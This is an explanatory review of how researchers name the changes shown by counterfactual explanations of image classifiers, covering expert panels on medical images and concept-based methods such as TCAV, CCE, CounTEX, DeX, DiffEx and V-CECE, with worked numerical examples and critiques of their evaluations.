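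### Explanations that fit either direction

Doctors can often explain a named change in either direction. One attribute for high blood sugar was the corneal arcus, a pale ring around the edge of the cornea that becomes more common with age. When medical experts first saw it, they did not know whether a thicker or thinner ring went with higher blood sugar. They expected a thicker one, because older patients tend to have worse control of their diabetes.

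In fact, a thicker ring lowered the predicted probability of high blood sugar. After talking to people who knew the dataset, the panel proposed a different explanation. The photographs came from a screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were relatively healthy. The researchers compared blood sugar and eye disease across ages in the data and found support for this. Without that check, they would have had little reason to prefer the second explanation to the first, except that it fitted the result.

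In chest X-rays, higher collarbones lowered the predicted probability that a patient was Black. Collarbones tend to appear higher in portable X-rays, which staff take at the bedside. Black patients in the United States have higher rates of hospital admission, so the panel expected higher collarbones to raise that probability. The researchers then counted the portable X-rays, which made up 75.9% of the images from White patients and 68.9% of those from Black patients. This difference fits the direction of the effect, but Lang and colleagues consider the explanation incomplete.

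A third attribute for race shows how a description can turn into an interpretation. The panel described bones that stood out more clearly on the X-ray and suggested denser bone as a possible reason. In the discussion section, Lang and colleagues write that this is, "simply put, bone mineral density as a predictor of race". But "more conspicuous bones" is the safer name, since nobody had measured the patients' bone density and the way the machine took or processed the picture might also make bones stand out.

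### One X-ray attribute with two opposite names

The study's clearest naming error concerns the classifier for abnormal chest X-rays. In the preprint's abstract, Lang and colleagues write that underexposure goes with a prediction of "abnormal". In the results, they attribute the same prediction to apparent over-exposure and add in brackets that the images are darker. In the discussion, they write that low exposure raises the probability of "abnormal". The published version has the same contradiction in the same three places.

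The panel's notes in the supplement help to resolve it. They describe "more apparent over exposure images (darker images)", and every passage that mentions brightness describes the images as becoming darker. A radiologist would call a dark image overexposed, because more radiation darkens conventional X-ray film, whereas a dark photograph is underexposed. Someone probably used the photographic meaning when summarising the radiologist's description, although the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

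The word "underexposure" could mislead a hospital that wanted to correct the problem. Staff would look for pale X-rays and might use more radiation, which on film would make the images even darker. "Darker image" would have been enough. Any reader could have checked that description against the animation, and it leaves the cause open. The panel thought the attribute might reflect portable X-rays, which vary more in quality and are usually used for sicker patients.

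The attribute for sex in the retinal photographs may have a milder form of the same problem. In the results, Lang and colleagues describe more visible blood vessels behind the retina as a sign of male sex and note that this contradicts earlier research. In the discussion, they describe pigmentation as a sign of female sex and say it adds to the evidence of differences between the sexes. These may well be two descriptions of one change, since more pigment would hide the vessels. If so, the wording affected whether the finding seemed to contradict previous work or extend it.

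### Changes the experts could see but not describe

Lang and colleagues report that the animations made changes in some attributes visible, but experts were "unable to clearly describe or rationalize" them, in medical terms or otherwise.

Experts can describe a change without being sure of its cause, as the panel did with the paler eyelid. An attribute that nobody can describe is more of a problem, because there is no wording for anyone else to check. It may combine several small changes, such as slight differences in texture and tint. It may also be something unrealistic that the generator introduced, or a real pattern that the classifier uses but doctors have never needed to name. The last possibility would be the most valuable scientifically, but the experts' inability to describe the attribute does not distinguish it from the other two.

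It is also unclear what share of a classifier's attributes doctors could put into words. StylEx's automatic filter selected 42 attributes across the eight classifiers, but the panel had time to discuss only 15 in detail. One expert in each field chose which ones, partly by whether the change was clearly visible and seemed physiologically plausible. This was a sensible use of the panel's time, but it favoured attributes that were easy to name.

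DeGrave and colleagues avoided this kind of selection because their dermatologists described every pair that passed the screening. They also allowed free text so that the answers would not depend on a predefined list. But the dermatologists could enter only attributes that they noticed and could describe, and the researchers acknowledge that human biases may have obscured patterns peculiar to the classifiers. An option such as "something else changed, but I can't say what" would have shown how often the dermatologists noticed a change they could not describe.

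### How much the experts agreed, and what it cost

Neither study provides a good measure of whether another expert would have chosen the same name. DeGrave and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But they calculated it between each dermatologist and the classifier, based on which picture looked more malignant. The dermatologists and classifiers generally agreed, except that ModelDerm had negative values on dermoscopic images. Scanoma agreed most with the dermatologists, but other classifiers predicted more accurately, so agreement with experts is not a reliable sign of a classifier's accuracy.

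The attribute scores average the two dermatologists' answers, which can hide disagreement. A score of 0.5 could mean that both noted an attribute in half the pairs, or that one noted it in every pair and the other never did. The shared list in the second stage would also have made their wording more alike.

The panelists who spoke after the clinicians had already read the clinicians' description, which for chest X-rays came from a single radiologist. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than two people independently writing the same word. The panel's strength was its range of explanations, since two dermatologists working alone would probably not have thought of survivorship or hospital admission rates.

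Both methods take a lot of work. The skin study used 192 photographs and five classifiers, which made 960 pairs. Each dermatologist needed about half an hour for every 20 pairs, or roughly 24 hours in total, not counting the screening. Training each of the ten generators took between a week and a month on one graphics processor. Each StylEx generator took eight days to train on four of Google's specialised chips.

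### Eye specialists in 2025

In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) generated retinal photographs with and without signs of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Participants who had to pick the generated photograph out of three were right 36.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Generated cross-sectional scans of the retina were easier to spot. Ophthalmologists identified the generated "healthy" scans 66.7% of the time, perhaps because the generator filled in the damaged areas without restoring the tissue's normal thickness.

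The researchers then asked five ophthalmologists to decide whether 20 real and 20 generated photographs showed retinopathy serious enough for a referral. They used only generated photographs that most participants in the first test had taken for real. The ophthalmologists gave the intended answer for 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the generated ones. The difference was not significant, but with so few photographs the uncertainty is large, and the reported confidence interval for the generated ones runs from about 64% to 88%.

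This result shows that doctors can apply a familiar diagnosis to the edited pictures, but it doesn't show which change led them to it. The researchers themselves identified small haemorrhages, swollen capillaries and fatty deposits in the images. They also noticed that some blood vessels became straighter when the generator had more freedom, and suggested that the method might be detecting another sign of the disease. Asking blinded ophthalmologists to describe the images in their own words could have shown whether other people saw the straightening too.

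Even then, the names would have been hard to attribute to the ordinary classifier, because Ilanchezian and colleagues used DVCE with its robust helper. Without the helper, the edits added barely noticeable lesions to healthy eyes.

Answers from a prepared checklist, like the one in the pathology study mentioned earlier, are easier to compare than free text, but they depend on who wrote the list. DeGrave and colleagues built their list from the dermatologists' own descriptions and kept a text field for anything new.

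## Matching changes to a fixed list of named concepts

Some researchers write a list of concepts, such as "stripes", "snow" and "blur", before they look for any change. They work out how the classifier represents each concept internally, then have a computer find the ones that account for a change of label. Nobody has to look at an animation and decide whether the eyes got bigger or darker, but an explanation can contain only concepts on the list.

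Most of these methods change a network's activations, the numbers it computes from a picture partway to its answer, instead of generating an altered picture. They then pass the changed activations through the rest of the network. This is fast and avoids the unintended changes, such as an added beard or pendant, that an image generator can introduce. However, the changed activations may not correspond to any possible picture, as with the mixed grids of Goyal and colleagues.

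*Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language* (2018) was an early attempt to use names, and it did so without looking inside the classifier. It takes phrases that distinguish the other class, finds those that don't apply to the image, and gives them as the reason for the decision. The paper acknowledges that this text is not meant to reflect the network's internal reasoning, so an explanation can describe both classes accurately and still misstate why the classifier made its decision.

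### Turning a concept into a direction

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which also tested heatmaps on pictures with captions, proposed a way to connect names to a network's activations. To define "striped", a user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Some of the experiments used only 30 pictures per concept.

The network turns each picture x into activations f(x) at a chosen layer. A linear classifier then learns a flat boundary between the activations of the striped pictures and those of the random ones. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the vector v of length 1 that points straight across this boundary to the striped side. The sensitivity of a class to the concept is

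S = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where h computes the logit of the class, say "zebra", from the activations, and ∇h is the direction in which that logit rises fastest. If the gradient is (3, −1) and v is (0.8, 0.6), then S is 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8, so a step of 0.1 towards "striped" raises the zebra logit by about 0.18.

The TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures for which S is positive. It describes the whole class and does not measure the size of the effect. Even two random sets of pictures produce a vector, so the researchers repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

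That test removes meaningless vectors but can't show that a vector has the right name. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. Someone told that a classifier is sensitive to "CEO" would not know how much of that sensitivity comes from pinstriped suits. Related concepts also overlap. The vectors for brown and black hair, for example, are far from perpendicular. The researchers suggest training such concepts against each other when the difference between them matters.

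### Combining concepts to correct a mistake

A sensitivity score describes the effect of a tiny step, which usually leaves the label unchanged. In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021) used the same kind of vector to find a change large enough to correct a misclassified picture. Their method, CCE, had a vocabulary of 170 objects, settings, textures and image qualities. They learned each concept from 100 pictures with it and 100 without it, and dropped the two that the linear classifier recognised less than 70% of the time.

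CCE then searches for weights w that make this sum small:

L(t(b(x) + Σ wᵢcᵢ), y) + α‖w‖₁ + β‖w‖₂

Here b(x) is the activations in the next-to-last layer, t is the rest of the network, and L falls as the probability of the correct label y rises. Each vector cᵢ is scaled so that a weight of 1 adds the largest amount of the concept found in its example pictures. The α term sums the absolute weights and pushes most of them to zero. The β term measures their overall size and discourages large individual weights.

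The search also can't add a concept that the picture already contains, remove one that the picture lacks, or add more of a concept than any example picture showed.

In an invented example with three concepts, a classifier has seen dogs only in snow and labels a photograph of a dog on a sofa "cat". The logit for "dog" is −1.2, so it has to rise by 1.2 to reach the threshold of 0. The logit is a weighted sum of the activations in the next-to-last layer, so the effects of the concepts in that layer add up. To keep the arithmetic short, the search looks for the smallest total weight that reaches the threshold.

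| Concept | Effect of a full unit | Weight without limits | Weight with limits | "Snow" missing from the list | Smallest sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ears | +2.4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Snow | +2.0 | 0 | 0.60 | – | 0.38 |
| Mountain | +1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

Without limits, the explanation is that the dog needs floppy ears, which it already has. The limits rule this out, and the search finds "snow" instead.

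Mountains themselves have no effect on this classifier, but most of the pictures that define "mountain" show snow. The "mountain" and "snow" vectors therefore have a cosine similarity of 0.75 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). If they are equally long, adding "mountain" has three quarters of the effect of adding "snow". If "snow" is missing from the list, the method reports "mountain" instead, and the result doesn't show that it is a substitute.

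The last column keeps the limits but minimises the sum of the squared weights. This splits the weight between the two concepts, and a reader might conclude that the classifier responds to snowy mountains. CCE uses both kinds of penalty but makes the first ten times as strong, so its results should usually be closer to the fourth column.

### Tests on classifiers with known flaws

Abid and colleagues built 20 classifiers with flaws much like the one in the example. Each recognised five animals, and in its training pictures one animal always appeared with the same concept, such as dogs with snow or cats with keyboards. The researchers then collected mistakes on pictures of that animal without the concept. On average, CCE ranked the missing concept among its top three for 95% of these mistakes, compared with 4% for a control classifier trained without the flaw.

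The control shows that the answer usually came from the classifier and not from the pictures or the vocabulary. But the control classifier also produced "water" for 66% of the bird pictures and "horse" for 50% of the dog pictures.

Trying each concept separately reached 91%, almost as good as searching for a combination. The combination search did much better for dogs with chairs (98% against 36%) but worse for dogs with sand (76% against 90%). Ranking concepts by the sensitivity score alone found the companion in only 0.3% of cases, but the score's inventors designed it for whole classes, not single pictures.

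The success rate also depends on counting the top three concepts. Abid and colleagues report lower success when they counted only the top one or two, mostly because related concepts ranked higher. For dogs with snow, "muzzle" and "dog" sometimes came first. A user who saw only the top concept would often get the wrong name.

The medical tests are less informative. One classifier had learned to detect a collapsed lung from X-rays taken from the front or back, and the researchers tested it on 150 misclassified X-rays taken from the side. The method identified "lateral view" as the concept to remove in all 150, but the researchers had chosen the side views and added the concept to the vocabulary, so they already knew what to look for. For skin diseases, "dark skin type" was among the top three concepts to remove in 23 of 24 misclassified pictures of allergic contact dermatitis on dark skin.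 This explanation is plausible because the training data contained 259 pictures of the condition on the lightest skin and only 24 on dark skin, but it doesn't rule out the effect of darker lighting, which DeGrave and colleagues could not separate from skin tone.

### When the right name is missing

Abid and colleagues repeated the 20 tests after deleting the companion from the vocabulary. These are some of the results:

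| Animal and its companion | Top five concepts without the companion on the list |
|---|---|
| Dog, snow | mountain, car, dog, minibike, headlight |
| Dog, bed | sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle, headboard |
| Cat, computer | faucet, keyboard, cat, inside arm, microwave |
| Bear, chair | food, candlestick, plate, lamp, fabric |
| Cat, mirror | inside arm, headlight, door frame, countertop, bathtub |

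They describe these lists as hints at the missing concept, and some are good hints. "Bedclothes" and "headboard" would make most people think of a bed. But the connection is much easier to see when the answer is in the next column. Given food, candlesticks, plates and lamps, a developer might reasonably conclude that the classifier expects bears in dining rooms, and collect pictures of bears away from tables that still contain chairs.

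For the skin classifier, CCE sometimes suggested stranger substitutes, such as "water" or "ashcan", possibly because their vectors resemble skin textures missing from the vocabulary. Abid and colleagues say that users can easily discard such suggestions and improve the vocabulary over time. That works when the suggestion is obviously wrong, as "ashcan" is for skin, but not when it is wrong but plausible, like "mountain" for a photograph of a dog.

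A longer list makes a missing concept less likely, but someone has to find pictures for every entry. Kim, Oh and colleagues also found that the choice of pictures affects the result, in *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space* (2023). They learned each of CCE's concepts twice, using a new random draw of 30 pictures each time. The two vectors for "stripe" had a cosine similarity of only 0.73, and explanations based on the two sets often ranked the concepts quite differently.

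Example pictures can also mix concepts, since grass and the colour green often appear together. In Abid and colleagues' test, the score for "greenness" rose, as it should, when they gradually turned photographs of green apples grey. But when Kim and colleagues used CCE to explain why a classifier had labelled a picture "Granny Smith" and not "strawberry", it gave a large weight to "grass", although the picture contained no grass.

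### Concepts given as words

CounTEX, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, needs no example pictures. It uses CLIP, which places images and text in one shared space. The direction for "striped" is the difference between CLIP's representations of two phrases:

v = CLIP("A photo of striped object") − CLIP("A photo of object")

The classifier has a different internal space from CLIP, so Kim and colleagues train one small network to translate its activations into CLIP's space and another to translate them back. Training requires no labelled pictures. It makes the first network's output for each picture match CLIP's representation of that picture, and the second network's output match the classifier's activations. A further loss term penalises any difference between a picture's activations before and after the round trip.

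To explain a decision, CounTEX translates the activations, adds a weighted sum of word directions, translates the result back, and runs the rest of the classifier. It adjusts the weights until the label changes, with penalties for using many concepts and for moving far from the original. In one case, a classifier labelled a hippopotamus "rhinoceros", and CounTEX's explanation was more "water" and less "field". When the researchers changed only the background, to show water, the label became "hippopotamus". This is good evidence for the explanation of that picture, because the classifier processed the edited photograph in the usual way.

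The translation is not exact. The error was between 0.22 and 0.33 in each direction, on a scale where two different pictures of the same class are 0.68 to 0.77 apart. The translation may lose some of what the classifier responds to, particularly faint patterns that CLIP is unlikely to represent.

For a larger test, Kim and colleagues used animal and bird datasets that list the attributes of each class. Polar bears live in snow and zebras don't, so an explanation of how to turn a zebra into a polar bear should rank "snow" near the top and "striped" near the bottom. They scored the rankings with the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect order. CounTEX scored between 0.73 and 0.81, and CCE between 0.58 and 0.71.

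However, this test compares explanations with facts about animals, not with what the classifier uses. Suppose two birds differ in their bills and their wings, and a classifier relies only on the wings. An explanation that ranks both attributes highly would score better than one that correctly ranks only the wings highly. According to the *Appendix for "Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space"* (2023), one of the bird classifiers was right only 63% of the time, so it had not learned everything that separates the species. Abid and colleagues built the flaw into the classifier themselves, which makes their tests more convincing in this respect.

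CounTEX also depends on CLIP's associations. Kim and colleagues argue that CLIP's huge training set makes it less likely to confuse green with grass. The apple example supports this, since CounTEX correctly gave "green" the largest weight. But CLIP learned from pictures and text from the web, and if people mostly write "wedding" under pictures of white dresses, the direction for "wedding" may include the dress. Kim and colleagues found that rewording the phrases, for example from "containing" to "having", hardly changed the explanations. This shows that CLIP treats the phrases alike, but every version would contain the same associations.

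CLIP also has a systematic gap between pictures and words. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites evidence that the two occupy separate cone-shaped regions of the space, so a picture of a dog and the word "dog" are further apart than one would expect. To correct for this, it subtracts the average picture embedding from each picture's embedding and does the same for words, using the 13,000 most frequent words in a set of captions. CounTEX avoids part of the problem because it subtracts one phrase's embedding from another's, which cancels anything common to all texts.

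The size of a weight is hard to interpret in any of these methods. *CLIP-QDA* (2023) finds the smallest shift in a single concept's CLIP score that changes the class, then divides it by how much that score normally varies, so a user can compare "pointy ears" with "fur" on the same scale. For some pictures, no shift in one of the two directions changes the class, so adding a concept may change it even though removing the concept never would.

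### Labels for changes that people can see

A list of names can also be useful alongside a visual explanation. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) attach names to the patch replacements of Goyal and colleagues. They first make the patches easier to compare by favouring replacements that show the same part of both birds, as judged by a separate network trained without labels. They also take patches from several photographs of the other species.

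To name the change, the method uses a detector for 15 bird parts and classifiers for 77 combinations of part and attribute, such as "hooked beak" or "striped wing". It approximates the bird classifier's weights by a weighted sum of the attribute classifiers' weights. This gives each attribute t an importance score sₜ for the original region and s′ₜ for its replacement. Among the attributes of the detected part, the one with the largest difference s′ₜ − sₜ becomes the label. In one example, both the colour and the pattern of a wing changed, and the label was "Add striped pattern to the wing".

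The label supplies the detail that viewers of the plain patches had to guess. The top attribute correctly distinguished the two species 74.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for the original patches and 46.7% for another method. But this again measures how the birds differ, not how the classifier tells them apart. The subtraction also makes sense only if both regions show the same part. With the same kind of network and a single replacement, the regions matched in only 36% of cases, although this was three times as often as before. The attribute classifiers also make mistakes, one of which led to the label "Add color blue to forehead".

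*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* labels complete counterfactual images. For each attribute on the list, a separate model g estimates how likely the attribute is in a picture, and the score is the difference between the two pictures:

score = g(x′) − g(x)

For numerical attributes, the researchers divide this by the range of possible values. They can also get a global explanation by averaging the scores over many pictures, after reversing the sign for edits that lower the classifier's output. In an average across 100 faces, "wearing lipstick" and "heavy makeup" scored highest for the age, attractiveness and gender classifiers.

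These scores describe what changed in the picture and don't depend on the target classifier once the picture exists, so an attribute that the generator changed by accident gets a score like any other. Here too, a change in one attribute can affect the scores of attributes correlated with it. Lipstick and make-up usually occur together in photographs of celebrities, so a model trained to detect one will probably respond to the other.

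The list had no label for hair length, which affected the results for the gender classifier. One edit cut a person's hair to just below the ears, but the five top scores were for make-up, lipstick, cheekbones, dark hair and rosy cheeks. In other pictures, "wavy hair" served as the nearest substitute. The researchers had also removed expressions such as "smiling" from the list to concentrate on fixed facial features, so the scores can't show whether their age classifier responds to smiles.

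They suggest restricting future edits to directions that the list covers, so that the labels account for the whole change. But then the generator couldn't show anything outside the list. The short haircut would never have appeared, and nobody would have noticed that the list lacked hair length. It would be more useful to measure how much of an unrestricted change the list fails to cover, so that users know to look at the picture when that amount is large.

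### Vocabularies taken from the images

Researchers can also build the list of concepts from the training pictures. *CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021) finds the regions of those pictures that most influence the classifier, groups similar regions together, and treats each group as a concept. For a given picture, it then looks for the smallest set of concepts to add or remove that changes the label, which it calls a fault-line. Turning a goat into a sheep, for instance, means adding wool and removing the beard and horns.

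A group of similar regions has no name, so someone still has to look at it and label it, for example as "wool". The grouping is also imperfect. The researchers obtained 57 concepts from 80 classes, and they removed noisy concepts and fault-lines by hand because they could not find an automatic method.

They tested the result on people with no background in computer vision, who studied 25 pictures with explanations and then predicted the classifier's behaviour on new ones. Participants scored 69.1% with fault-lines, 72.1% when a dialogue system also chose which fault-lines to show, 49.7% with TCAV, and 21.4% without explanations. However, each group had only 12 people, and they saw a selection that the researchers had cleaned up. In the test on the 20 flawed animal classifiers, an earlier version of fault-lines found the companion 73% of the time, but Abid and colleagues had to write their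 own implementation of it, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

DeX, the method that Baia and Cavallaro published in December 2025, makes a new vocabulary for every picture. They apply it to a subjective decision, whether a photograph is private or public. A vision-language model first describes the photograph in detail, and a language model reduces the description to tags such as "man", "woman" and "romantic moment". DeX then tries every combination of up to three tags. For each one, it subtracts the corresponding text direction e from the representation x of the photograph and checks whether the classifier's answer changes from private to public:

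x̂ = x − e

It keeps the successful combinations that best balance a confident new answer with a small change, then shows the three that differ most from one another. For a photograph of a driving licence, one explanation was "license, woman, issuing agency".

DeX found at least one such explanation for 99.4% of the private photographs in one dataset and 92% in another. CounTEX, with a fixed list of privacy concepts, reached 100% in both but often needed more than 50 concepts. Its explanations were also nearly identical for many photographs. A separate tagging program found 75% to 77% of DeX's tags in the pictures, compared with 12% to 35% of CounTEX's top concepts. DeX was likely to do better on this comparison because it takes its tags from a description of the picture.

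It matters more whether the tags affect the classifier as the explanation suggests. Baia and Cavallaro added random noise vectors in place of concepts. With 200 vectors per photograph, at least one produced a "public" answer with a confidence of 0.7 or more for 3% of photographs in the first dataset and 26% in the second. A photograph with ten tags has 175 combinations of up to three, so DeX makes almost as many attempts. So in the second dataset, a changed answer is only weak evidence that a tag is the reason, even at that level of confidence.

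The vocabulary is specific to each photograph, but a tag has the same effect in all of them. The privacy classifier takes a weighted sum of the numbers in x, so subtracting the direction for "woman" changes its logit by the same amount whether the woman fills the frame or stands in the background. CCE has the same limitation in the layer that Abid and colleagues used, apart from its rules about which concepts can be added or removed.

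DeX also only removes things, so its tags cannot account for a photograph that counts as private because it lacks something, such as a crowd or a stage.

A vocabulary made from the picture can still have gaps. In one photograph, six people sit around a dining table. The description mentioned them, but the language model's tags were "dining table", "chairs", "cups", "bottle", "backpacks", "conversation" and "studies". In another, three women pose at a wedding, and the only tags were "wedding dresses" and "green dress". Baia and Cavallaro suspect that the presence of people is enough to make a photograph private in this data, but DeX could not give that explanation for either picture because it had no tag for people.

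## Editing an image one named concept at a time

DeX had no tag for the six people around the dining table, but anyone who suspected they mattered could remove them from the photograph and run the classifier again. Image generators that follow written instructions now make such edits easy. A person or a language model names a concept, an editing program makes the change, and the classifier's response shows whether the edit had an effect. GIFT also edits images this way, but it takes its concepts from counterfactual images.

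Naming the concept before editing the image removes the need to name the change afterwards. But the edited image may not match the name, because the editor can draw something else, make no change, or alter other things as well.

### A search through GPT-4's list

DiffEx, the method in *Explaining in Diffusion*, starts by showing GPT-4, a vision-language model, a few pictures of one subject, such as birds. The prompt includes an example of the output format and asks for every feature that an image editor could change. GPT-4 returns an outline with up to three levels. In it, "beak" contains "beak colour", "beak shape" and "beak size", and "beak colour" contains "yellow", "black" and so on.

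An editing program called LEDITS++, running on the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, then applies an attribute s to N photographs. The attribute's score is

I(s) = | (1/N) Σ C(g(xᵢ, s)) − (1/N) Σ C(xᵢ) |

where g(xᵢ, s) is the edited version of photograph xᵢ and C is the classifier's logit for the class under study. The first version of *Explaining in Diffusion*, from December 2024, instead averaged the absolute changes of the individual pictures. If adding a hat raises the score by 0.4 for half the faces and lowers it by 0.4 for the other half, the older formula gives 0.4 and the newer one gives 0. Neither shows the direction of the effect, so users have to look at the pictures for that.

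GPT-4 generates too many attributes to test every combination, so DiffEx uses a beam search, which follows only the most promising branches. It scores the broadest groups first and keeps the best B of those above a threshold. It then adds the more specific attributes within each group, keeps an addition only if it scores higher than its parent, and repeats this at the next level down.

Suppose B is 2 and, for an age classifier, "eyebrow features" scores 0.5, "mouth features" 0.4 and "accessories" 0.1. The search would continue with eyebrows and mouths and never try glasses, which belong to "accessories". An editor told only to add accessories has to pick one, and a hat may affect the classifier differently from glasses.

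The paper also shows that some attributes have little effect separately but a large effect together. Changing only a woman's lip colour or only her eye make-up barely moved the classifier's age score, but changing both shifted it strongly towards younger. The search could miss such a pair if both attributes fell below the threshold on their own.

### What DiffEx found

The supplement to *Explaining in Diffusion* lists the ten highest-scoring attributes for each of four domains. This table shows the top three and bottom two of each list.

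| Classifier | Highest scores | Lowest of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | eyebrows 0.74, make-up 0.50, moustache 0.47 | facewear 0.11, hair 0.10 |
| Bird species | upperparts colour 0.55, head colour 0.55, beak shape 0.38 | crest 0.13, feather texture 0.04 |
| Leaf health | base colour 0.97, vein colour 0.91, tip colour 0.89 | discolouration 0.04, orientation 0.03 |
| Retinal disease | glaucoma 0.43, subretinal haemorrhage 0.42, intraretinal haemorrhage 0.35 | optic disc haemorrhage 0.05, cataract 0.04 |

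Some of the results are useful because they would be hard to guess from the class names. Adding a collar made a classifier much more likely to label an animal a dog, perhaps because more of the dogs in its training pictures wore collars. Adding a tractor or a dirt road to a picture of a place raised a classifier's score for "rural", and removing the caviar from a picture of a meal raised the score for fast food. StylEx, which works with close-up faces and single leaves, would do poorly on the scenes that DiffEx can edit.

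The leaf scores are harder to believe. "Base colour" has the highest score and "discolouration" nearly the lowest, although a discoloured leaf is one whose colour has changed. The editor probably changed the images differently for the two phrases. A user who tested only "discolouration" would have concluded that this classifier hardly responds to colour.

The retinal list has a different problem because "glaucoma" and "cataract" are diagnoses. If an editor adds "glaucoma" to a picture and it then scores as more diseased, the user still doesn't know what changed in the picture. A doctor would have to look at the edit and describe it, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

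The researchers also present DiffEx's longer list of attributes as a sign that it covers more than StylEx. But the comparison doesn't hold the classifier fixed, since the StylEx lists appear to come from the original paper and DiffEx ran on other classifiers. Skin pigmentation came first in StylEx's list for age but is missing from DiffEx's top ten, even though GPT-4 had proposed "skin colour". This may be because the two classifiers differ or because the editor handled skin badly.

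The best evidence that DiffEx can find a real weakness comes from retraining. An age classifier was right 95% of the time overall, but only 68% of the time for people with bangs. Retraining it with 100 edited pictures of people with bangs added to its 1,000 training photographs raised that figure to 96%. Doing the same with pictures of people wearing make-up raised a gender classifier's accuracy from 91% to 95%.

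### When the editor draws the wrong thing

LEDITS++ sometimes fails to draw what the text describes. The supplement shows three faces where it failed to properly add a mole, a nose ring or big earlobes. An attribute that the editor can't draw gets a score near zero, as does one that doesn't affect the classifier's output. A low score is therefore evidence about the classifier only if somebody has checked that the attribute appeared.

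Edits also have side effects. Fifty online participants compared original and edited pictures and rated, from 1 to 5, how well each edit showed the intended attribute and how free it was of other changes. Ratings for freedom from other changes averaged 3.16 for birds and 3.20 for faces, barely above the middle of the scale, although the paper concludes that the edits minimised unrelated changes.

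Side effects matter most when they push the classifier in the same direction as the named attribute. The face classifier is based on CLIP, and Stable Diffusion XL processes its instructions with text encoders from the same family. If both models associate make-up with youth, an edit meant to add make-up might also smooth the skin a little, and the classifier might respond to the skin. "Make-up" would then get a high score because of the smoother skin.

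In a second study, 35 participants chose which of four attributes best described a picture of a bird. They were right 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx and 53% with heatmaps. But those in the DiffEx condition saw the attribute's name next to the picture, while those in the StylEx condition saw only the edited picture. The study therefore mostly shows that seeing an attribute's name helps people pick it, rather than that DiffEx explains edits better. The StylEx result may be more informative, because it suggests that without a label, and with only four names to choose from, people missed the intended change almost a quarter of the time.

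*Hide and Seek* (2026) finds photographs that match a written concept, masks the concept in each and measures how the classifier's output changes. It then divides the average effect by a measure of how much the effect varies, which lowers the score of concepts with erratic effects. Because the method draws nothing, it can't introduce errors such as the wrong kind of beard. But a mask also hides whatever else is in the same place, so covering a smile also covers any lipstick.

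### Matching the objects in two photographs

DiffEx tries attributes from a general list on every photograph. *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) chooses the edits for each photograph by comparing it with a real photograph from the other class. Both photographs must come with a list of the objects in them, such as "car", "person" and "pole".

Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues introduced the matching method in 2022 in *Conceptual Edits as Counterfactual Explanations*. It uses a hierarchy of concepts, which V-CECE takes from WordNet, a database that arranges the meanings of English words from general to specific. The penalty for replacing one concept with another is the number of links between them. The penalty for deleting or inserting a concept is its distance from the top of the hierarchy, so specific concepts have higher penalties than general ones.

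This invented example uses a much smaller hierarchy than WordNet. "Thing" is at the top, with "artefact" and "living thing" below it. Artefacts include vehicles (car) and structures (pole and building), and living things include persons and plants (tree). A driving classifier outputs "stop" for a photograph of a car, a person and a pole, and "move" for one of a building and a tree. Both photographs also contain a road, which needs no edit. The table shows the cost of each edit.

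| | Becomes a building | Becomes a tree | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Person | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Pole | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Newly inserted | 3 | 3 | – |

Choosing the edits with the lowest weights first doesn't give the lowest total here. Turning the pole into a building and deleting the person have a weight of 2 each, but the car must then become a tree, which adds 6, for a total of 10. The lowest possible total is 8, from turning the pole into a building (2), turning the person into a tree (3) and deleting the car (3). With so few objects, anyone can check every combination by hand. For longer lists, V-CECE uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that finds the complete pairing with the lowest total without trying every one.

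V-CECE then makes the edits one at a time and runs the classifier after each. One program finds the object and another outlines it. Stable Diffusion v1.5, an image generator from 2022, then repaints the outlined area and a margin around it. V-CECE uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a vision-language model from Anthropic, to choose where a new object should go and to predict what was behind a deleted one. It stops when the classifier's label changes or no edits are left.

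The researchers tried three ways of ordering the edits. In the "local" order, Claude 3.5 Sonnet selects the most sensible next edit for the current image. The "global" order starts with edits that often separate the two classes across the whole dataset. The third order uses only the edits proposed for that image but ranks them by the global scores.

### What the guarantee covers

Spanos and colleagues describe the list of edits as provably minimal and write that making all of them is guaranteed to change the class. The guarantee holds in a narrow sense, because after all three edits in the example, the list of objects matches that of the second photograph, which the classifier has already labelled "move".

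The edited picture still differs from the second photograph, however. It has the first photograph's road, light and camera angle, and three patches painted by Stable Diffusion. The classifier has never processed this picture, so it may not give it the same label as the second photograph. In *Choose your Data Wisely*, Dervakos, Thomas and colleagues (2023) give the example of an animal in a forest that a classifier labels "wild". Their method may suggest replacing "forest" with "bedroom", but they write that there is no way to know whether the classifier would label the altered image "domestic", because they can't edit its pixels. They recommend feeding the classifier pictures of wild animals in bedrooms to find out.

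V-CECE can edit the pixels, and its results show how much the distinction matters. With DenseNet-121, an older convolutional network trained to decide whether a car should stop or move, 11% to 15% of the pictures still had their original label when V-CECE ran out of edits, depending on the order in which it made them.

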